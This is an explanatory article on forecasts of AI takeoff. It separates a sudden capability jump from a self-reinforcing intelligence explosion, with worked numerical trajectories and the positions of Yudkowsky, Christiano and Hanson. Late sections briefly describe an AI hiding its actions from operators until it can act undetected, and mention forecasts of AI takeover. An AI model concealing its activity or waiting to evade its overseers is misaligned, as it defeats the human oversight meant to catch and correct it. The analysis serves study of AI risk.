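# Discontinuity and intelligence explosion as separate questions in forecasts of AI progress

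## What do "discontinuity" and "intelligence explosion" mean in forecasts of AI?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often consider two possibilities for the time around when machines match people at most intellectual work. In a *discontinuity*, or jump, AI capabilities rise far above the earlier trend within a short time. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further, until progress is almost vertical. Writers have often treated the two as one under headings such as "fast takeoff" or "the singularity", but a forecaster can expect either one alone, both, or neither.

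*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) defines the two separately. Its reference point is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can, individually or collectively, do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do, or learn to do it quickly by human standards. Martin and Eth preferred this term to "artificial general intelligence" and "transformative AI" because many readers associate those with assumptions about the nature of intelligence or of advanced AI.

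Surveys of AI researchers use the abbreviation HLMI in a different sense. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes HLMI in these surveys as machines that outperform humans at every task. The wording of the question affects forecasts a good deal. In a 2023 survey cited in the review, the median estimate gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, while the median date for "full automation of labor", which requires deployment as well as ability, was 2116.

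*Takeoff* is the transition from AI somewhat below HLMI to AI far above it. The *capability trajectory* is the curve of AI capability plotted against time, and the questions of discontinuity and intelligence explosion both concern its shape. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's overall conclusion. Sarma and colleagues count the speed of takeoff as one of three cruxes in AI forecasting, along with whether scaling up existing methods will be enough and how fast advanced AI would transform the economy.

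### The MTAIR project

Martin and Eth wrote their post for the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in the debate over catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and how they relate. The team built on an earlier diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

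Each node in the map stands for a hypothesis or a crux, and an arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should shift one's probability for the second. The arrows need not follow cause and effect. For example, one runs from the date of HLMI to the number of scientific breakthroughs still missing. Someone who expects HLMI soon should expect that number to be small, even though an early date does not cause it to be small.

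The takeoff part of the map has four outputs:

- whether an intelligence explosion will happen;
- whether there will be a discontinuity around HLMI without self-improvement;
- how fast the world economy will grow once HLMI has matured as a technology;
- whether many comparably powerful systems will share the capabilities of HLMI, or a few systems (perhaps only one) will hold them.

Capability and economic growth appear separately because one can change without the other, for instance if AI advances rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it. The 2021 post is qualitative, while later work in the project, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, used probabilities and added a second layer of uncertainty to represent how widely the experts' estimates varied.

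### Discontinuity

Martin and Eth define a discontinuity as "a very large and very sudden jump in AI capabilities", with improvement significantly faster than a projection of the previous trend. For example, if capability had doubled every six months for years, a new system that delivered four years' worth of doublings at once would be a discontinuity. Another doubling on schedule would not be one, even though progress would be fast. The definition doesn't quantify how large or sudden a jump must be, so borderline cases are a matter of judgment.

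In mathematics, a discontinuity is a break in a curve, where the two sides do not meet. Forecasts of AI use the word more loosely. An enormous rise in capability over three weeks could count as a discontinuity even if capability passed through every value in between, which would make the curve mathematically continuous. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* likewise notes that "continuous" does not have its mathematical meaning in that term, since a continuous function can describe even a very abrupt takeoff.

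The jump may take AI up to HLMI, from HLMI to something much stronger, or both. One possible cause is a last missing component that makes all the others useful. If capability shoots up because AI is rapidly improving AI, Martin and Eth count that as part of the intelligence explosion, not as a discontinuity, however abrupt the rise. This keeps the two questions from overlapping, but it also means that we can't tell whether a discontinuity has occurred from the shape of the curve without knowing what caused it.

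Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on what is measured. No single scale covers general intelligence, test performance and economic usefulness, though Martin and Eth treat them as one variable and acknowledge that this is a simplification. They give the example of a future language model whose accuracy on a language test rises from 99% to 99.9% with ten times the computing power. The error rate falls tenfold, in line with the trend, so the test shows no discontinuity. But if the weaker model can plan only a day ahead and do little more than write news articles, while the better one can plan a year ahead, well enough to run a company, there is a discontinuity in economic usefulness. Martin and Eth want to answer their question in economic terms, but the evidence on how capability grows with computing power comes from test performance, and they acknowledge that this may not change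 until AI is much closer to HLMI.

### Intelligence explosion

Martin and Eth define an intelligence explosion as a process in which HLMI speeds up the advance of HLMI hardware or software so much that "the rate of progress approaches vertical over a large range". The process depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. This loop alone does not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may make the next one so much harder to find that the extra research ability can't keep up and growth slows.

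The growth meant here is roughly hyperbolic, so the doubling time keeps shrinking instead of staying constant as it does in exponential growth. If capability took twelve months to double, then six, then three, and so on, it would double infinitely many times within two years. Some fundamental limit would presumably stop this first, so the definition requires only near-vertical progress over a large range.

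Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They call a milder condition "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to make progress accelerate even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs don't grow. Such an acceleration might last only until it hits a bottleneck. MTAIR's definition of an explosion falls between these two, since it requires the explosion to continue over a large range of capability but doesn't require capabilities to become infinite.

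An intelligence explosion has no set starting date. After HLMI arrives, AI might improve at a moderate pace through several complete doublings before any explosion begins. Martin and Eth ask whether an explosion will *eventually* happen. They assume that if the first kind of HLMI could not set one off but another feasible kind could, someone would eventually build the other kind. A discontinuity, by contrast, has to happen around the time of HLMI.

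Their wording does specify a starting point, because the acceleration comes from HLMI. Cunningham and colleagues set no such threshold. In their models, AI of any level contributes to research, to varying degrees.

### Earlier versions of the two ideas

The statistician I. J. Good put forward the explosion argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), more than half a century before MTAIR. He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His argument starts once the first such machine exists, and it doesn't depend on whether engineers got there gradually or by a jump.

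The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), defined takeoff by the clock. The measure is the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories describe a duration and leave the cause open, as Bostrom's own model of the process makes plain. In the summary that the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives of it, the model is a single equation:

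Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance can rise sharply because recalcitrance drops suddenly, for example when researchers find the last key insight the system needs. It can also rise sharply because optimization power increases rapidly once the AI itself supplies most of the effort (Bostrom calls that point "crossover"). The first case looks like MTAIR's discontinuity and the second like its intelligence explosion, but either could produce a "fast takeoff".

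The term "slow takeoff" has also caused confusion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave it an economic meaning in 2018: world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. Sarma and colleagues remark that this would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* adds that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because developers use AI to develop AI throughout a smooth takeoff but do so seriously only towards the end of an abrupt one.

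The phrase "technological singularity" combined even more ideas. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Eden uses "discontinuity" differently from MTAIR, to mean a turning point in human history beyond which nobody can foresee events, by analogy with a black hole's event horizon. This turning point may last anywhere from a few hours to decades. In these accounts acceleration also leads to the discontinuity, whereas MTAIR's definition excludes any jump that comes from AI accelerating AI.

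Still, someone could accept some of these elements and reject others. Eden discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepted acceleration and superintelligence but rejected discontinuity because he thought the step to superintelligence need not be more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier increases in complexity.

### Why "recursive self-improvement" is a poor technical term

Many writers call the loop behind an intelligence explosion "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who extended Good's argument in the 2000s, with popularising the phrase and perhaps coining it. People now use it for quite different things. In a note for METR, an organisation that assesses risk from frontier AI, two of its researchers found three conflicting uses:

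- any feedback from the capabilities of AI models to the improvement of AI models;
- feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate of growth itself keeps rising;
- improvement that AI carries out with full autonomy.

The two researchers decided to give up the phrase as a technical term and to ask instead how strong the feedback is.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), the longer survey they cite, shows how widely the meanings differ. In an essay for the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark applied the term to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and added, "We are not there yet." Writing alone that same month, Clark called this the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories.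 On the loosest of METR's three meanings, recursive self-improvement has been going on for a long time. People may therefore disagree about whether it has begun only because they define it differently.

The post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates an "easy" version of recursive self-improvement, in which AIs replace human AI researchers and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" version, in which an AI rebuilds itself in a more efficient form and keeps its memories and goals. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that related labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate very different ambitions, from systems that revise their own outputs to systems that conduct AI research.

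The strict meaning can also mislead readers into treating full automation of AI research as enough for an explosion. Good made this assumption when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, because ideas may become harder to find as research advances or because the loop may stall if it lacks an input such as computing power or data. "Feedback loop" is the safer term because it doesn't imply how strong the loop is.

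## Why are these two questions rather than one?

A trend can change in level or in slope. A price that jumps overnight and then climbs at its old rate has shifted in level, while one that starts to climb faster without jumping has changed in slope. A discontinuity is a shift in level, whereas an intelligence explosion is a change in slope that keeps reinforcing itself. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth drew the resulting combinations as four curves without numbers and warned readers to take them as qualitative. The numbers below are only an illustration, but they make the differences easier to see.

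### Four trajectories with numbers

Let A be AI capability, scaled so that HLMI is at A = 1, and let t be the number of years since HLMI arrived. Suppose that in all four trajectories, capability doubled every year before then.

- *Neither*: capability goes on doubling every year, so A = 2^t.
- *Jump only*: a new system multiplies capability by 16 at t = 0, after which yearly doubling resumes, so A = 16·2^t.
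- *Explosion only*: there is no step, but the feedback loop takes over and capability follows dA/dt = 0.693·A^1.5, so A = (1 − 0.347t)^−2.
- *Both*: capability jumps to 16 and then follows the same law as in the explosion-only case, so A = (0.25 − 0.347t)^−2.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress would have produced the same gain. A 16-fold jump is four doublings, so by this measure it equals four years of progress at the earlier rate of one doubling a year.

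The explosion-only law is dA/dt = 0.693A^1.5, where dA/dt is the speed at which capability A grows and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. It differs from yearly doubling only in the growth exponent p, which is 1.5 instead of 1. The percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to the square root of A, so it doubles whenever capability quadruples. Integrating from A = 1 gives A^−0.5 = 1 − 0.347t. The right-hand side reaches zero after 2.89 years, when A becomes infinite.

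| Years after HLMI | Neither | Jump only | Explosion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 22.6 | 1.5 | 170 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 2.3 | beyond the asymptote |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 10.6 | – |
| 2.5 | 5.7 | 90.5 | 56 | – |
| 2.8 | 7.0 | 111 | 1,140 | – |
| Vertical asymptote | none | none | 2.89 years | 0.72 years |

The asymptotes are features of the equations rather than predictions about actual AI progress. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the feedback loop, people who use such equations claim only that the curve fits well over a large range of capability before some limit applies.

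Three months after HLMI, the explosion-only world is less than 1% above the old trend, so an observer would have little reason to suspect anything unusual. After one year it has still hardly left the trend, at 2.3, while the jump-only world is at 32. The explosion-only world overtakes the jump-only world at about 2.6 years and is ten times higher about eleven weeks later. Which of the two counts as "faster" therefore depends on when someone compares them.

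The explosion-only curve is also smooth everywhere. Its slope doesn't jump at t = 0, because both laws give the same rate of growth at A = 1. Yet the curve climbs from 56 to 1,140 in under four months, so a smooth takeoff can be fast. In the "neither" world, capability still grows about a thousandfold in ten years, because it doubles every year.

A jump also brings an explosion forward. Multiplying capability by J multiplies the percentage growth rate by J^(p−1) and shortens every later doubling by the same factor. With J = 16 and p = 1.5, the factor is 4, which moves the asymptote from 2.89 years to 0.72. The jump skips the 2.16 years that the loop alone would need to get from 1 to 16. At p = 1 the factor is 1, so the jump-only world keeps its old growth rate. The calculation assumes that the jump improves AI's research ability as much as its other abilities. A jump in a skill that doesn't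 help AI research would not move the asymptote.

A later start to the explosion delays the asymptote. If capability kept doubling on schedule for two more years and the loop then started in the same way from A = 4, the asymptote would come 4.9 years after HLMI instead of 2.9.

### Feedback without an explosion

The feedback loop can also be too weak to sustain exponential growth. If p is 0.5, the law becomes dA/dt = 0.693·A^0.5, whose solution is A = (1 + 0.347t)^2. Capability reaches 1.8 after one year and 2.9 after two. The first doubling takes 14 months, the second 20 and the third 29. AI is still improving AI, but each improvement adds less, in percentage terms, than the one before.

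This curve falls behind the old trend because the equation leaves out the other drivers of progress, such as human researchers and growing supplies of computing power. Suppose instead that these keep doubling capability every year and the weak loop adds to them, so that dA/dt = 0.693·A + 0.693·A^0.5. Growth starts at twice its former rate, and capability reaches 9 after two years, compared with 4 on the old trend. But the lead never exceeds a factor of four, which is two years of ordinary progress, and growth slows back towards yearly doubling.

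For most of the first two years, this fizzling loop with outside help is ahead of the explosion-only trajectory. An early acceleration is therefore poor evidence of an explosion, even if AI causes it. An explosion requires the growth rate to keep rising, and whether it does depends on the exponent.

### A model with separate settings for suddenness and strength

*Modelling Continuous Progress*, a post from 2020, separated two similar properties by extending Bostrom's equation. The post lets part of the effort to improve the system come from outside and part from the system itself:

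Rate of change in I = I × (c + s·f(I)·I)

Here I is the system's intelligence and c is the constant outside effort. The function f(I) is the share of its intelligence that the system can usefully apply to improving itself. It rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve centred on human-level AI. The parameter d controls how abruptly that share rises, and s controls how powerful self-improvement is once it is under way.

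Changing d while holding s constant makes the transition smoother or sharper. In one set of runs, the smooth version reached human-level AI at t = 1.5 in the model's units of time, while the abrupt version did so only after t = 2, because in the smooth version AI had been helping with research all along. Changing s alters the pace after the transition. With s at 0.1, takeoff was much slower even when the ability to self-improve arrived fairly abruptly.

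The post then scaled one run to the world economy, an assumption it called "irresponsible", starting from a doubling time of about 23 years. In a smooth scenario with powerful self-improvement, successive doublings took 9 years, 4 years and about 1 year. In the abrupt scenario, the first two doublings took 23 years each and the third took about a year. Three doublings took about 14 years in the smooth scenario and about 47 in the abrupt one.

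The runs show that an abrupt start and a powerful feedback loop are different properties, but they can't show which scenario is likely because the parameters are arbitrary. The setting d also doesn't correspond exactly to MTAIR's discontinuity. It controls how suddenly the feedback loop switches on, which MTAIR would treat as part of the explosion, whereas the jump in the four trajectories can happen without a loop.

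### How "fast" and "slow takeoff" merged the questions

Bostrom measures takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Applying this measure to the four trajectories requires a value of A for superintelligence, and there is no agreed value. The table gives the time from HLMI, in years, for three possible values.

| Superintelligence at | Neither | Jump only | Explosion only | Both |
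|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 10 | 3.3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A = 100 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| A = 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

With the threshold at 100, a jump without an explosion and an explosion without a jump take about the same time, differing by no more than three weeks. The jump is faster if the threshold is lower, and the explosion is faster if it is higher. So a forecast of how long takeoff will last doesn't show whether the forecaster expects a jump or an explosion.

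In the 2018 post that did much to spread the term "slow takeoff", Christiano noted that he was not addressing whether an intelligence explosion would occur, which he thought very likely. The post was about what happens beforehand, and in particular whether weaker AI would already have transformed the economy. "Slow takeoff" was therefore not a denial of the explosion, and one section of the post was headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". The label fits Christiano's current expectations even less well. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of revised forecasts, reports that he now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months.

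Replacing "fast" with "discontinuous" didn't entirely remove the ambiguity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) uses "discontinuous" for a sudden step in capability and also for a sudden step in its rate of change. An explosion that starts abruptly is discontinuous in the second sense, but not under MTAIR's definition. The post still separates the two questions, arguing that self-improvement alone doesn't imply discontinuous progress, because AI may first speed up research slightly, then considerably, then enormously. To get a discontinuity from self-improvement, one must also assume that the ability to self-improve arrives all at once.

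*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) grew out of frustration that people would argue for a slow or fast takeoff but, when asked to be specific, turn out to mean something unexpected. One definition compares takeoff with the trend in world output. On that definition, steady exponential growth is not a takeoff, even if superintelligence eventually arrives, and "slow" takeoff means growth whose doubling time shrinks gradually, which makes it the option that most resembles an explosion.

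#### A fast takeoff without a jump

In a 2023 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson examined how quickly AI could advance without any jumps. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them. AI can meet the 20% threshold before anyone deploys it.

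In Davidson's model, capability rises continuously with *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The length of takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute it takes to automate the last 80% of tasks and how fast the supply grows. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much as 20% automation. The supply would probably grow more than fivefold a year in this period, and could grow a hundredfold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take nearly six years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth. The gap could also be much smaller. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and scaling up an AI model by that much would take about ten times the training compute. AI would cross a tenfold gap in six months at the faster rate.

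Davidson gave a 15% probability to a takeoff of less than a year even if progress had no sudden kinks, and 60% to one of less than five years. These are personal judgments that Davidson described as not robust. Davidson's model assumes a smooth relation between compute and capability, so it can't rule out a jump, but it does show that takeoff could be very short without one.

A takeoff can be fast even when AI improving AI is only one of several causes. In the simulations, automating AI research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Much of the remaining speed came from better chips, human research and spending, and in takeoffs of under a year, the rapid diversion of the world's chips into training played a central part.

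The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing Davidson's report, compared this kind of progress with the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still very steep. Alexander had previously called such scenarios "slow" and offered the review as a correction. Using the interactive version of the model, he found that most changes to the settings moved the dates but left an intelligence explosion in place. The explosion disappeared when he made extra researchers almost useless or let the tasks that AI couldn't do hold up everything else, and neither change has anything to do with jumps.

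A short and smooth takeoff could happen even without the loop. In a later discussion of the terminology, one participant imagined that training the first AI to transform the economy takes 3×10^33 arithmetic operations, and that training larger models is enough to reach superintelligence at 10^34. Developers might cover that difference, a little over threefold, in a year. Both thresholds could still be decades away, so a "short takeoff" isn't necessarily soon.

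#### Speed by the clock and speed relative to people

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", as replacements. In the same discussion under it, another participant suggested separating speed by the clock from speed relative to people. Humans can learn from AI systems, use them as tools and share what they discover about them. If these ties are strong, human understanding may keep pace with a takeoff that is very fast by the clock, and what matters is the size of the largest single jumps. If the ties are weak, speed by the clock largely determines whether the takeoff looks discontinuous to people. This proposal separates the two questions differently, because people might or might not keep up with a smooth explosion, depending on how much of the new ability they can use.

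Writers in 2026 still use the old terms in incompatible ways. The host's introduction to Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a sceptical essay on self-improvement, uses "fast takeoff" for the result of AI getting better at improving itself. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls the usual endpoints, human-level AI and superintelligence, "very slippery" and proposes measuring takeoff speed by progress in the physical world. On this measure, if AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by 2028, takeoff speed is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields such as batteries and robotics then make in each calendar year.

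On Cotra's "fast" view, software improves itself to far beyond human level within months, and centuries' worth of physical technology follows in months or less. On the "slow" view, the self-improvement loop also has to run through factories and chip production, which takes longer but still produces an unrecognisable world within years. Both views contain an accelerating feedback loop. They differ on how much of the physical economy the loop has to pass through, not on jumps or on whether an explosion happens.

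### Is a steep enough curve a jump for all practical purposes?

The explosion-only curve eventually becomes so steep that the distinction may seem pedantic. When A reaches about 670, about 2.8 years after HLMI, the next 16-fold gain takes only a month, so a monthly plot of capability would show the same step as in the jump-only world. A commenter on *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* described a more extreme case, a program that gains "total cosmic power within a millisecond", and asked what evidence could show that the improvement had been continuous. Commenters on *continuity assumptions*, a post about how beliefs about continuity shape views of AI safety, objected that developers release AI systems one at a time, so all progress comes in steps and the only question is their size.

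*Modelling Continuous Progress* comes with a discussion that allows for a "practical discontinuity", in which one project seems to the rest of the world to explode out of nowhere. Either a true jump or a sufficiently steep curve can produce one. The difference may matter little to someone who learns of the new system only when it acts.

Still, even if the two curves match for a month, they call for opposite forecasts for the next month because their causes differ. In the jump-only world, capability rises 16-fold and then takes another year to double, as it did before. In the explosion-only world, a 16-fold gain in a month leads to another in about a week, because the same feedback loop is now running on better AI. In its reply to the commenter, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly says that whether progress is continuous depends on how it relates to existing trends and on the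 dynamics inside the system, so the length of the final rise isn't enough to decide the question.

The two worlds also differ in the period before the steep part. The explosion-only world doubles nine times before its 16-fold month, with the doublings taking about 10, 7, 5, 3.6, 2.5, 1.8, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 months. Someone measuring capability would have more than two years to notice that the doubling times were getting shorter. In the jump-only world, the doubling time stays at a year until the day of the jump, so the jump could not be predicted from the trend.

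*continuity assumptions* describes how such a warning might help. A steep but continuous curve passes through intermediate systems, such as AI that has begun to deceive its developers but does it badly. Developers who test for deception throughout training could catch it at that stage, try out remedies and slow down or stop. With a true jump, they might go straight from a harmless system to one that defeats their tests. But the warning helps only if developers have time to act. In the model, the last few intermediate systems arrive only weeks and then days apart, so developers would have to respond to the early signs, when the curve is still close to the old trend.

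Different measures would also be needed to limit a discontinuity and an intelligence explosion. The feedback loop in an intelligence explosion needs each new system to work on the next, so developers can slow it by keeping new systems out of research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced a small version of this at Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei runs. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving the capabilities of future AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly short. Häggström supposes that self-improvement, once under way, would run through six more generations of Anthropic's models, so the waits would add up to only 84 days. This objection is to the length of the pause, and a longer pause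 would slow the loop more.

A pause of this kind would not reduce the effect of a jump in capabilities. If one training run takes a system from well below HLMI to far above it, the system already has its new abilities when the 14 days begin. Developers would have to hold back the training run or keep the finished system from being used at all.

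## Who has defended each of the four combinations?

Published positions cover three of the four combinations. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth summarised their understanding of the public views of Yudkowsky, Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson, and added the view of a generic sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
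| Discontinuity around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant doublings on the way | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks to months | Doubling over years or longer |
| Many comparably powerful systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hanson and the sceptic both answer no to the two main questions, but they expect very different rates of economic growth. An economy that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every five years grows by 15%. Early in takeoff, Hanson even expects faster growth than Christiano, who expects output to take about a year to double at first.

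### Yudkowsky: a jump and an explosion

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the subject in 2008 in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that in ordinary technological progress, engineers use computers to design better computers, but their brains stay the same. An AI that redesigned itself would have no such fixed part, since each improvement could also make it a better designer. He argued that this loop would either fizzle out or run away, because steady exponential growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

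Yudkowsky often compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each one causes. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online discussion, he pointed out that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 produce very different results. Over 10,000 generations, the first shrinks a reaction to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial rate, and the second multiplies it about 22,000 times.

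The comparison shows how a small, smooth improvement could turn a shrinking feedback loop into a growing one, but it is weaker evidence about speed. A generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a new generation of AI takes weeks or months to train. At one generation a month, a process growing by a factor of 1.001 per generation would take 58 years to double. A fast takeoff would require a factor well above 1 or much shorter generations.

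In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looked for evidence on the strength of the loop. The paper is about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much cognitive ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He later described his method as taking a historical observation and working out what lower bound it puts on the curve relating investment to results. His main observation was human evolution, where he saw no sign that returns had fallen steeply.

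He argues for a jump separately. In the 2021 discussion he disputed the assumption that a system with 95% of the technology will have a large share of the impact. He said that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, added only a little innovation to earlier AI yet broke the trend in Go performance. He also noted that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year before it and carried 10% as many transactions. General intelligence might similarly depend on a core that does little until it is complete.

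Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's behaviour can change abruptly even if its capability rises gradually. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. By MTAIR's definition, this change would not be a discontinuity, because the AI's capability need not have risen faster than the trend.

### Hanson: neither, but very fast growth

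Hanson's argument in the 2008 debate was about how innovation works in an economy:

1. Useful systems depend on a great many parts and pieces of knowledge, and most progress comes from many small improvements to them. A single insight rarely accounts for much of the total.
2. Firms buy from each other, copy each other and hire each other's staff, so improvements spread.
3. A project that improves its own tools therefore gains a little on its rivals, who soon share in the gain. It can't outgrow the rest of the world by itself.
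4. If AI speeds up growth, it will do so across the whole economy.

Hanson tested the third step on an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools. The closest real example he found was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who tried in the 1960s to use computers to make his team better at developing computers. The laboratory produced the mouse and much else that people still use, but it never came close to overtaking the wider economy. Yudkowsky could reply that the brains of Engelbart's team stayed the same, and that AI would remove this limit.

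Hanson based his forecast of the speed of growth on history. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The two transitions sped up growth by factors of roughly 280 and 60. Another transition of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

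During such a transition the growth rate would rise steeply, and for a while the curve could look like the start of an explosion. But Hanson expects growth to settle at a new constant rate, so the increase would not keep reinforcing itself. Martin and Eth took the same approach for worlds without an explosion. The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions alone suggested a doubling time of days to weeks, which they planned to adjust for how easy AI is to improve after HLMI. Because they had only two past transitions to draw on, their estimate was uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

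The fourth step, that growth will be shared, depends on how easily AI projects can exchange what they learn. Martin and Eth note that HLMI is more likely to spread across many systems if AIs can easily trade knowledge and code improvements. Hanson's argument is weaker if projects keep their best methods secret, or if one system's improvements are useless to another. High fixed costs could also leave only a few leading projects, even if progress is smooth.

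### Christiano: an explosion without a jump

Hanson's gradualist case passed to Christiano, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the later debate. Christiano's post *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) revived some of Hanson's arguments and added others, but he used them to reach a different combination. He accepted the explosion and rejected only the jump. The argument runs as follows:

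1. It is easier to build a somewhat worse version of a technology than the best version, so before there is an incredibly intelligent AI there will probably be a slightly less intelligent one.
2. The slightly worse AI would be almost as useful, both economically and militarily.
3. Because it would be so valuable, people will invest in it as soon as they can. If someone can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth spending half as much on one that could "merely radically transform the world".
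4. The most powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed drastically.

Christiano also applied the first step to self-improvement. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it, so research should speed up gradually. He also did not expect a jump when AI takes over the last tasks in a process, because by then people would be adding only modestly to the output, and removing them would not remove a serious bottleneck.

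He thought this reasoning had a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He expected continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* labels "continuous, but fast". In the fast takeoff he rejected, annual growth would go from 3% to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

The second step is the weakest. It is true of a car engine with 95% of the best engine's power, but not of a bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river. Christiano defended the step by arguing that AI developers aim for usefulness. If general ability is very useful, they will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it early, so it should first appear in a weak form and then improve. This makes a jump less likely, but only if a weak form exists and developers can find it.

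In 2021 Christiano described how he expected AI to overtake human researchers. Total research output is the sum of human and AI contributions, and AI's contribution grows faster. Suppose people contribute 1 unit a year and AI contributes one-sixteenth of a unit, doubling every year. AI then adds 6% to human output in the first year, 25% after two years and 100% after four. After six years, research is going five times as fast as it would with people alone. This growth involves no sudden jump, and the example leaves out the feedback loop, which would make AI's contribution grow even faster.

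Christiano suggested that AI might at some point double the speed of the whole field, then double it again six months later and again three months after that. He asked why AI should overtake people only once it can double its ability in ten seconds, since an AI that takes a year would already be about as fast as people.

### Where Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagree

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion, and both accept that an AI that is great at self-improvement will have a weaker predecessor. In the 2021 discussion, they disagreed about how much earlier that predecessor would appear. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre version might come a month earlier, or possibly an hour. Christiano replied that a final system able to explode within a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, that could "foom in a month" ("foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion). That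 earlier system would then have set off the explosion.

Yudkowsky and Christiano traced much of their disagreement to different views of investment. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's success to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard and easy gains remained. He expected companies to be spending trillions of dollars on AI by the time it could transform the world, and he thought an industry of that size would already have found the easy gains. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

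Yudkowsky doubted that the size of the industry would rule out a discontinuity. He thought the decisive system might come from an unusual area of the field that nobody had invested in, and that it might still be a prototype when it became dangerous.

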